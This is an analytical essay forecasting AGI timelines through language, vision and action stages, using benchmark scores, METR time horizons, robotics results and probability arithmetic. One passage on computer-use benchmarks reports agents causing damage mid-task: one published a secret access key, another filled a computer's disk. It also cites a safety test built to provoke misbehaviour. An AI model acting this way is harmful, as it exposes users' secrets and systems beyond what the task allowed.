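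The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success over repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

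A few percentage points of accuracy can greatly change how often an agent finishes a job. If a job requires an agent to look at something twenty times, any mistake ruins the result, and errors are independent, an agent that is right 97% of the time finishes only 54% of its jobs. To finish 90%, it must be right about 99.5% of the time. A forecaster who counts the vision stage as complete at 97% is therefore predicting a very different event from one who waits for 99.5%.

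Other recent tests show much larger gaps between models and people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly, left after removing those that models found easy. Models had three tries at each one. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 images and 234 videos to test what people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. Of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on both.

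| Test | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench, right at least once in three tries | 65.6% | 100%, by design |
| The same, counting questions only | 27.5% | 100%, by design |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, images | 55.6% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, videos | 51.1% | 91.9% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, physical and spatial questions | 53.6% | 94.9% |

Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had mastered, so the first row doesn't show that the best model fails at a third of everyday seeing. Their scoring was generous, though, because a model that was wrong twice and right once still got the point. Guo and colleagues' reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous or needed only sharp eyesight, so their test is less obviously biased against models. Video was harder than images for 23 of their 25 models, by an average of about 7 points, which supports Perez's worry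 that video would be the demanding part.

For setting a stage's duration, the change in score between versions of a model is more useful than the score itself. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5%, Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and people scored 93.1% overall. If each new version gains another 14 points, Opus will match people after three or four more versions. Scores usually rise more slowly as they approach the top, so it may be better to assume that the odds of success grow by the same factor each time, which gives four or five versions. At six months per version, human-level scores would be roughly two years away under these assumptions. This estimate relies on only one step between two models, and progress can be uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (31.2% against 30.0%), and then GPT-6.1 Sol jumped to 46.6%.

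The causes of failure fit what Han and colleagues found about learning from text. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to misperceiving what was visible, 41% to misjudging something hidden or implied, and only 5% to faulty logic. Models that learned to reason largely from text fail mostly at perceiving images. Longer reasoning will not fix those errors, so a forecaster should look at progress in encoders and visual training data when estimating how long the rest of the stage will take.

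Models completed the vision stage in March 2023 by the loosest tests, far sooner than Perez expected. As of November 2026, they had not completed it under any test that requires them to see about as reliably as people. If we count from when GPT-4 passed the bar exam, Perez's four-year median for vision falls in March 2027, which could still prove too early.

### The dispute over starting with language

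Perez's route assumes that a strong language model is a sound base for everything else. The main argument for this is that general ability seems to come from learning on text. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* lists abilities that language models gained as developers trained them with more computing power, including common sense, understanding of social situations and some physics. If predicting text teaches a model this much about the world, vision only has to supply the missing details, and an encoder that takes little compute may supply most of them.

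Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, thinks the order is wrong. He founded AMI Labs to build world models, AI systems that predict what will happen next in their surroundings, including the effects of their own actions. The company says that "Real intelligence does not start in language". LeCun accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying they will not lead to human-level intelligence at all.

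Part of his argument is about data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's view that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Eric Xing, whose institute in Abu Dhabi released a world model called PAN 2 in November, similarly argues that nobody learns to swim from theory alone (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026).

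The other part is about what a model should predict. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so guessing the next one is manageable. The next frame of a video contains millions of details, many of which nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of light on a cup. AMI therefore argues in its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), that predicting raw sensor data works poorly. LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the next observation. If a robot is reaching for the cup, the summary should keep the positions of the cup and the gripper and leave out the flicker. Xing's PAN 2 also predicts changes in an internal summary, but then reconstructs the video from it so that people can check the prediction against what happens.

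LeCun's best-known prediction about language models proved wrong. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because he believed no text explains this. According to 80,000 Hours, within months GPT-3.5 could predict this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 did so easily. Han and colleagues' experiments help explain why, since they showed that models can learn a good deal about the visual world from text alone.

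Models are still better at answering correctly in words than at judging a real scene. On the physical and spatial questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best model was 41 points behind people, and most mistakes about what is physically possible came from misjudging size or fit. A supporter of LeCun could reasonably expect these mistakes from a model trained on text. But the gap is closing quickly. OpenAI's Sol models improved from 26.3% to 45.8% on these questions between versions 5.6 and 6.1, and as far as outsiders know, the company had not switched to LeCun's approach.

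World models have also progressed. Meta trained one called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot data. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that it completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks in unfamiliar but controlled laboratories. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, describes a newer design that improved on the success rates of earlier JEPAs, from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

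These results are good evidence that video teaches useful things about physical action, but weak evidence that a world model has to come first. To support that second claim, researchers would have to show that a world model can acquire language and reasoning more easily than a language model can acquire vision, and experiments in picking up cups don't test this. Joint pretraining might also make the order irrelevant, because a model like Atlas learns from text and video at the same time. Agreeing with LeCun doesn't necessarily mean predicting a late date either, since 80,000 Hours notes that even he now expects AGI in "several years".

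The dispute does affect the chance that the vision stage succeeds, which Perez put at 2/3. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave a 70% chance that language was a sound base, and gave vision a 90% chance of succeeding if it was and a 20% chance if LeCun was right that it wasn't. The overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, close to Perez's figure. If the evidence since then raises the 70% to 85%, the overall chance rises to about 80%. An increase of that size seems justified for a model that can discuss pictures, but a forecaster should raise the chance by less for a model that has to judge whether the car will fit.

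## Judging the action stage, on screens and in the physical world

Perez expected the action stage to take zero to six years after vision, with a median of two. It could take no extra time because the most promising method needed no further invention. Once a strong model could see and read, a user might just tell it what to do, perhaps with an example or two, as people already did with GPT-3. The alternative was to build the model into a larger system and train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by reinforcement learning, which Perez thought could take a while to get working.

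Developers eventually combined the two. People give today's agents instructions in ordinary language, but developers also train the model itself with reinforcement learning, rather than a separate policy around it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining and reinforcement learning, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Instructions alone were not enough, at least not immediately. GPT-4 could interpret images in March 2023, but two years later the best agents could still manage only a minute or two of work on a screen.

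Perez named two tests of action, navigating web pages and trading stocks. Trading is a poor test because skill is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points from year to year. It would have to trade for 36 years before its average lead over the market was two standard errors above zero, a common rough standard for ruling out luck. Tasks on web pages and in desktop software are easier to judge, because somebody can check whether the agent booked the right flight.

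### Horizons in nine domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the best attempt to put different kinds of action on one scale. With almost no new testing, METR worked out the time horizon that would produce each model's score on nine benchmarks built by others. It chose benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take a person.

When scores are available for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR can fit both the horizon and the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Some benchmarks have only a single overall percentage, which isn't enough to fit both. For these, METR took the rate from its software tasks, where each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and fitted only the horizon.

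Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and an agent completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. About 2.3 doublings of task length would make those odds even, which puts its horizon at about 10 minutes. If the true slope were half as steep, the horizon would be nearly 50 minutes. The benchmark contains no tasks of either length, so its score cannot show which estimate is right. METR warns that errors can be large in such cases, though on its own software tasks the shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method.

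Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved by only 0.6 doublings a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

METR could not give a useful time horizon for watching videos, because longer videos were only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about an hour-long video may depend on only a few moments, whereas an hour of work usually involves many steps that can each go wrong.

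Nine benchmarks are also a narrow sample of human work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills these tests mostly leave out. Because computer use was the only domain with a very short horizon, the study could not show whether abilities that start far behind tend to catch up.

### The lag between software and screens

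If the horizon for computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizon for software, it must double 5.3 to 6.6 times to reach the horizon that software has now. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the current pace for software, that will take 19 to 24 months. This assumes that the gap has lasted since 2025 and that both horizons grow at the same rate.

Newer tests allow a rough check. OSWorld, the main benchmark in METR's comparison, consists of desktop tasks that take people a median of about two minutes. People completed 72.36% of the original tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

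That paper introduces a much harder test of 108 workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old web portal. It must find the amounts in a pile of receipts, match them to bank records, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the workflows.

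If we treat every task as having the median length, METR's shortcut gives Opus 4.8 a similar horizon on both tests. Its score of 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies about 13 minutes, and its 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies about 20 minutes. Results by task length suggest a lower figure. The slightly weaker GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, which implies a horizon of about 7 minutes if those workflows average half an hour.

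METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, which is 36 to about 100 times as long as these estimates. The gap in mid-2026 was therefore about as large as the one METR had found a year earlier. Horizons on screens had grown from one or two minutes in spring 2025 to between 7 and 20 minutes, which is roughly three doublings in 15 months. Five months per doubling is a little slower than for software, but errors in the starting or ending estimates could easily explain the difference.

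The lag stays constant only if the two rates are equal. If agents improve more slowly on screen tasks than on software, the lag grows as the threshold gets longer. The table below starts from 25 minutes in November 2026, one sixty-fourth of METR's 27 hours for software, and assumes that the software figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on screens | Months to a working day (8 hours) | Months to a work year (2,000 hours) | Lag behind software at a work year |
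|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 | 37 | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 15 | 44 | 22 months |
| 5 months | 21 | 61 | 39 months |
| 7 months | 30 | 85 | 63 months |

The mid-2026 results show no sign that time horizons on screens were catching up, though faster growth there is possible. Readers of *Cross-domain time horizon*, an early version of METR's study, noticed that horizons had mostly grown faster in domains where they were short, but that version covered only a handful of domains.

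### What the computer-use scores leave out

Since June the published scores have risen quickly, but they measure different things.

| Test | What the score counts | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks only | Partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Benchmark score | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% |

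The 72.6% isn't comparable with the 20.6%, because it includes credit for unfinished work and excludes tasks that need internet access. Opus 4.8 had already earned a partial score of 54.8% on the full test. Partial scores also can't be converted into completion rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, yet GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. Full completion is the better measure for forecasting when an agent can take over a job, because a half-filed expense claim is worth less than half as much as a filed one.

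The AutomationBench figure for Gemini comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's November successor scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. Those scores also include partial credit, and graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of the public tasks.

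The checking programs make mistakes too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In some cases the agent had found a valid solution that the checker did not recognise. In others the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

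On OSWorld alone, the checker was wrong about 17.5% of the failures it recorded. OSWorld 2.0 had people solve each task and checked for this kind of error, so its error rate is probably lower. Even if the rate were the same, correcting the errors would raise Opus 4.8's completion rate from 20.6% to about 35% and its implied horizon from 20 minutes to 46. That is a little over one doubling, or four months at software's pace. The audit looked only at recorded failures, so it could not detect cases where a checker passed bad work.

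A better reason for optimism is that the main cause of failure has changed. In a dispute over METR's early version, its author guessed that computer use was so far behind because models were bad at acting coherently over many steps, while a commenter blamed poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse. The commenter had good evidence at the time, because *OSWorld* had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. Models have since become much better at clicking, and Dong and colleagues found that most genuine failures came from bad planning or not checking results. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

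Software projects also require memory and checking, so progress on those should help agents with both software and screen tasks. It is therefore more plausible than in 2025, when agents had a separate problem with using the mouse, that their progress on screen tasks will keep pace with their progress on software. The shared requirements also suggest that better vision alone won't complete the action stage.

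Cost could delay when agents meet a target that includes a cost limit. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted workflow, or roughly $350 for each one it completed. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for the median workflow, so the agent was over four times as expensive, close to the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost. Newer models may be cheaper, and they are faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

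An agent can also do damage while completing a task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a software project along with a secret access key, and another filled the computer's disk while downloading audio. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, whose tasks are chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. An employer would probably still want a lower rate before letting an agent use the company's bank account unsupervised.

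By a loose test, agents had completed Perez's action stage by June 2026, when Opus 4.8 scored above the original human baseline on short desktop tasks. That was at most three years and three months after GPT-4's exam results in March 2023. Perez had expected vision to take twice as long as action, but by the loosest tests, vision took no extra time and action was probably the slowest of the three stages.

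### Self-driving as a warning

Cars are the physical agents with the longest public record, and people who expect a long delay usually cite Tesla's slow progress. A domain that is six doublings behind and gains 0.6 doublings a year takes ten years to catch up. In the early version of METR's study, Tesla improved sixfold in three years, or about 0.86 doublings a year, which would shorten the wait to seven years.

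But in the early version, Tesla's horizon was similar to the horizons for software and mathematics, not six doublings behind them. The ten-year figure therefore applies to a hypothetical ability that starts as far behind as computer use and improves as slowly as Tesla's driving. Some household robots may fit that description, but the driving data do not show that any do.

The need for high reliability has held self-driving cars back. METR estimated their time horizon from the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, a car has a 50% chance of going 0.69 times the average gap without one. A car that averages 90 minutes between disengagements therefore has a horizon of 62 minutes, which would be respectable for a programming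 agent but dangerously short for a taxi.

The same car would need an average gap of 1,000 hours to finish 99.9% of one-hour trips without help. That is 9.4 more doublings, or nearly 16 years at Tesla's pace. According to a *Fortune* headline in September 2026, Tesla's fine print still required the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road. Driving is an extreme case, but METR (2026) notes that some office tasks also need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

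Tesla may also be the wrong company to extrapolate from. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several cities, and METR thinks it is probably far ahead. People have quoted a rate of one disengagement every 17,000 miles for Waymo. At 30 miles an hour, that is one every 560 hours or more, so about 99.8% of one-hour trips would finish without one. *Cross-domain time horizon* treats the figure as unreliable without a precise definition of what it counts, and Waymo doesn't publish the data that METR would need. Tesla's figures have their own bias, because people may turn the system on only where they expect it to work.

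A forecaster who uses driving as a precedent therefore has to choose between Tesla, which is still years from working unsupervised, and Waymo, which already does so in selected places. Tesla is the more relevant precedent for a robot that must work in any home, and Waymo for one that works in a single well-mapped warehouse.

### From camera images to motor commands

Like other multimodal models, a vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction, but it outputs robot movements instead of words. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of people controlling robots. The model learns to predict what the person did next.

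*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a typical set-up, a simulated robot with two arms on a table. The model receives images from one camera on the head and one on each wrist. Each command sets the positions of six joints and a gripper on each arm, 14 numbers in all, and the robot takes 25 commands a second. Folding a towel would require 1,500 commands if it took one minute. A small error early on can leave an arm in a position that never appeared in the training recordings, so the model has no example to copy.

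This robot is part of RoboDojo, a benchmark that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built to test such models on 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Some tasks test whether a model can cope with new lighting and up to 25 distracting objects. Others require precision or memory. In one memory task, the robot watches another arm put objects in a basket and must then repeat the order.

Even the long tasks are short by human standards. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) gives limits of 200 to 1,900 steps per task, or 8 to 76 seconds if each step is one command. No one has published a time horizon for robots on METR's scale, but a perfect score here would show competence only at tasks lasting about a minute.

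General-purpose models have recently begun to compete on RoboDojo with models built for robots. A general-purpose model processes the images and specifies a movement. Ordinary software then carries out the movement, for up to 250 steps at a time in Auriga's case, so the model doesn't have to produce 25 commands a second. This is close to the method Perez thought most promising, because the developers give instructions to an already trained model without changing its parameters.

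Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated tasks in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had scored 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the model beat most systems built specifically for robots and improved even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. One Anthropic employee predicted that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too", meaning that general methods with plenty of computing power would beat specialised engineering, as they have in other parts of AI.

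The jump from 27.6% to 64.9% between two versions of one model is the strongest recent evidence for a short physical lag. It needs some discounting because the software between the model and the robot also affects the score. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a better interface raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 14% and cut its token use by 65%. A simulator also omits many causes of failure in real robots, including slippery contacts, noisy cameras and imprecise motors. Anthropic has shown Fable controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, but the video shows only successes, so it can't establish a success rate.

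### How long a body might add

The most common argument for a long lag is that robot data are scarce. The internet supplied trillions of words that people had written for other reasons, but hardly anybody had recorded joint positions during everyday tasks such as washing dishes. Fanqi Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that robots' performance in new settings rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more recordings from the same place soon stopped helping. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered. The model improved as the company added training homes, up to about a hundred, but it still often made mistakes.

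Under a power law, collecting more data can make a robot good enough to demonstrate long before it is reliable enough to sell. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting data in ten times as many homes halves the failure rate. Cutting failures from 10% to 5% would then take 1,000 homes instead of 100, which a company could afford. Cutting them to 0.1% would take more than 400 million homes, so the company would need another method, or robots that collect their own data while customers use them.

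Reinforcement learning works fastest when a computer can simulate the situation and score the result, as in chess. This is harder in the physical world because simulations of it are imperfect, and a person may have to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly. Practice on real robots is slow because each robot gains only one hour of experience per hour, and mistakes can break the robot or the objects it handles. If the forecast is for a product, hardware adds further delay, because factories have to build the hands and motors after they are designed.

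The case for a short lag is that developers may need far less robot data than this suggests. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned mostly from video, needed only about 62 hours of it. Fable 5.2 got better at robot tasks through general training. Simulators can run many different scenes at once, and *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* tests agents that collect experience in one set of simulated layouts before trying to use it. If robots mostly need to understand the scene and plan the next step, progress on screens will carry over, and only fine control will need special data.

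AI-aided research could also shorten the wait. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should have to. The estimate concerns well-defined tasks on computers, and nobody has shown a comparable acceleration in robotics.

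Faster research would shorten only some of the work. Suppose a robot needs four years of research and then two years of collecting data and building hardware. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from six years to four. Doubling it again cuts the total to three, but the total can't fall below two years unless researchers also find a way to avoid the physical work.

On balance, the recent results justify forecasting a much shorter lag for a single impressive demonstration than was defensible a year ago. They are little help in predicting when a robot will work safely in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the published evidence is mostly about simulated tasks that last a minute.

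### Writing the stage into a forecast

A forecaster should write separate entries for action on screens and action in the physical world, each with a test, a required success rate and a starting date. The starting date is easy to forget. Perez counted from the end of the vision stage, but developers also worked on action during that stage, so a duration counted from today may include time that the vision stage already covered.

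For a digital-only target, a reasonable test is whether an agent can complete 80% of connected workflows that take a person a full working day. Starting from a 25-minute horizon at 50% success, an agent needs 4.2 doublings to reach eight hours and another 2.3 to raise its success rate on eight-hour tasks to 80%. That takes 24 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 33 months if each takes five. The forecast range should be wider than these doubling times alone imply, because the 25-minute starting point is itself uncertain and real office work is messier than benchmark tasks.

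If general models transfer well to robots, useful robots might arrive two or three years after useful screen agents. If robots improve as slowly as Tesla's cars have, the gap will be ten years or more. The forecast should spread its probability over both the optimistic and pessimistic cases, because their average of about six years describes neither.

The entries below are illustrative judgements, with durations counted from November 2026. Like Perez's, these durations assume that the action stage succeeds. The last column gives the chance that existing techniques will be enough, provided that language and vision are already good enough.

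| Target | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long computer work, 80% success | 1 year | 2.5 years | 6 years | 90% |
| One robot assembles a complex model, once | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 80% |
| A robot does ordinary chores in most homes, 99% success | 3 years | 8 years | 25 years | 60% |

The 90% for screens is far above Perez's 1/2 because agents already complete short tasks, and the remaining risk is that they never become dependable on long ones. The second row resembles the robot requirement in Metaculus's stricter question, which a single success can satisfy. The third row has a much later median, even though the robot's body could be identical, because the robot has to succeed in kitchens its developers have never seen and almost never drop a plate.

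## Combining the stages into one route

Once each stage has a duration and a chance of success, the forecaster must combine them into one date and one probability. Perez added the durations to get a range of 2024 to 2037, with a median of 2029, and multiplied the chances to get 25%. Both calculations depend on how the stages affect one another.

### Adding the durations

Perez's shortest times for language, vision and action are 1.5, 2 and 0 years, which add up to 3.5 years. Counting from August 2020, that gives early 2024. The longest times add up to 16.5 years, which gives early 2037, and the medians add up to 8.5 years, which gives early 2029.

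Suppose each stage's range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the stage takes less than its shortest time and a 5% chance that it takes more than its longest. Adding the shortest times together and the longest times together gives a 90% interval for the whole route only if the stages always run short or long together. If they are independent, the chance that all three take less than their shortest times is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A quick stage usually makes up for some of the time lost on a slow one, so the 90% interval for the total is narrower than the added range.

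A common approximation is to take the distance from each median to the end of its range, square the distances, add them and take the square root. On the early side, the distances are 1, 2 and 2 years, which combine to √9 = 3. On the late side, they are 2, 2 and 4 years, which combine to √24, or about 4.9. The route therefore takes between 5.5 and 13.4 years, which puts arrival between about 2026 and 2034. Perez's range of 2024 to 2037 would then contain more than 99% of the probability.

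The three stages are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because they rely on the same chips, companies and researchers, and a shortage of any of these would delay them all. The forecaster's errors are also likely to be in the same direction, because someone too optimistic about language is probably too optimistic about vision. The forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the distances for each pair of stages, adding up the three products, and adding twice the correlation times that total before taking the square root.

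| Correlation between each pair of stages | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early 2026 | Early 2034 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | Early 2025 | Late 2035 | 11 years |
| 1 | Early 2024 | Early 2037 | 13 years |

Nobody has measured this correlation. An intermediate value seems safer to assume than either extreme, so Perez's range was probably somewhat too wide for a 90% interval.

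The median has a separate problem. Averages always add, but medians generally don't when the distributions are skewed. Perez's action stage could finish two years before its median or four years after it, and language is lopsided in the same way. Bad surprises are larger than good ones, so when the stages are independent, the total tends to exceed the sum of the medians. A simulation shows by how much:

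```
repeat 100,000 times:
    total = 0
    for each stage with its low, median and high:
        z = random draw from a standard normal distribution
        if z < 0:  time = median + z × (median − low) / 1.645
        otherwise: time = median + z × (high − median) / 1.645
        total = total + max(time, 0)
    record 2020.6 + total
sort the recorded dates
read off the dates 5%, 50% and 95% of the way down the list
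```

The number 1.645 makes each stage's range a 90% interval, because 90% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall between −1.645 and 1.645. The median route takes about nine years, which moves the date from early 2029 to August 2029. Six months hardly matters here, but the gap grows with the number of stages. For ten independent stages like Perez's action stage, the medians add up to 20 years, but the median total is about 25. Someone who plans a long project by adding up the time that seems most reasonable for each step will therefore usually finish late.

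### Stages that overlap

Adding durations also assumes that nobody starts on a stage until the previous one is complete. If separate teams work on all the stages from the beginning, and no stage needs the results of another, the route takes only as long as its slowest stage. The simulation would then record the longest of the three times instead of their total.

| Order of work | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
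|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | 2026 | 2029 | 2034 |
| All stages at once | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |

The order of work changes the route's median duration by more than four years, longer than the median for any single stage. When all the stages run at once, the route takes a median of 4.4 years. This is slightly longer than the 4-year median for vision alone because language or action is sometimes the slowest stage.

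The parallel dates are too early, because Perez was estimating the extra time vision would take once a strong language model existed. Starting vision without one would take longer. In practice, only some of the work can begin early. Suppose that half of the vision work, such as building image encoders and collecting video, can be done during the language stage, while the other half needs the finished language model, and that half of the action work can be done before vision is complete. At the medians, language takes 2.5 years, the rest of vision takes 2 more and the rest of action takes 1. The total of 5.5 years gives early 2026 instead of early 2029.

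Developers did overlap the work, and GPT-4 passed the loosest tests of language and vision at the same time.

Overlap also reduces the effect of a delay. If language takes a year longer than expected, a sequential route finishes a year later, but a fully parallel route finishes only about three months later at the median, because vision would often have finished last anyway.

### Multiplying the chances of success

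Perez's chance for the whole route is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The rule behind this is

P(all three succeed) = P(language) × P(vision, given language) × P(action, given language and vision)

The rule holds however closely related the stages are, as long as each factor after the first assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose a forecaster thinks scaling is equally likely to work well, giving each stage a 90% chance of success, or badly, giving each a 30% chance. At the outset, every stage has a 60% chance, and multiplying the three chances together gives 22%. But success at language would be evidence that scaling works well, which would raise the chance for vision to 75%, and success at both would raise the chance for action to 84%. The correct chance that all three succeed is 60% × 75% × 84%, or 38%.

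In that example the stages are equally hard, so the factors rise from one to the next, whereas Perez's fall. This could be right if action was so much harder than the other two stages that it still had only even odds after both succeeded. Alternatively, Perez may have updated too little on hypothetical successes. If each of the three factors should have been 10 percentage points higher, the chance for the route would have been 39%.

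### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, thinks this kind of error is so common that forecasters should give up the method. The wiki page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

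A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had already won the first four, because winning those would show he was much stronger than Silver had thought.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's full description of three problems with multiplying the probabilities of stages. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities, or they know to use conditional ones but fail to imagine how much the earlier successes would change their minds. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so they treat optional steps as necessary. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely. For example, if an event with a 90% probability is split into 24 equally likely steps, each step needs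 a probability of about 99.6%. Someone who gives each step 95%, thinking that is already rather bold, will get 29%.

Yudkowsky calls this method "a doomed methodology" and cites as an egregious example jefftk's estimate of the chance that cronics works (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). jefftk replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities and that no other route to revival was likely enough to matter. An early version was faulty because it had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. jefftk also argues that listing the steps makes people notice what could go wrong, and that businesses successfully use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers.

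The business example supports multiplying the probabilities, but not the guesses that go into the multiplication. A company can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figures are already conditional on reaching the previous stage. A forecaster has to guess the probability of getting from vision to action, because there is no large set of AGI attempts to count.

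Listing many alternative routes to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy can cause the opposite error, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true chance for each is 2%, the combined chance is only 18%, and few people can tell 2% from 10% by intuition.

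Perez's forecast holds up fairly well against Yudkowsky's list. It has only three stages, their chances are conditional on one another, and the definition of the event requires all three abilities. The remaining 75% goes to the breakthrough route, which covers everything else. The weak point is that 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 are the sort of middling numbers people choose when they are unsure.

### A forecast of less than 1%

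*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry for a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, uses many more stages. Under the contest's strict criterion, AI had to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The essay multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, to get a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

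The first three conditions lower the estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would develop the necessary algorithms in time, a 40% chance that AI could then learn faster than people do, and a 16% chance that running it would cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. These multiply to 3.8%. The other seven conditions cover cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production, and the absence of derailments such as wars, pandemics and depressions. Together they reduce the estimate by another factor of about ten, even though their probabilities average more than 70%.

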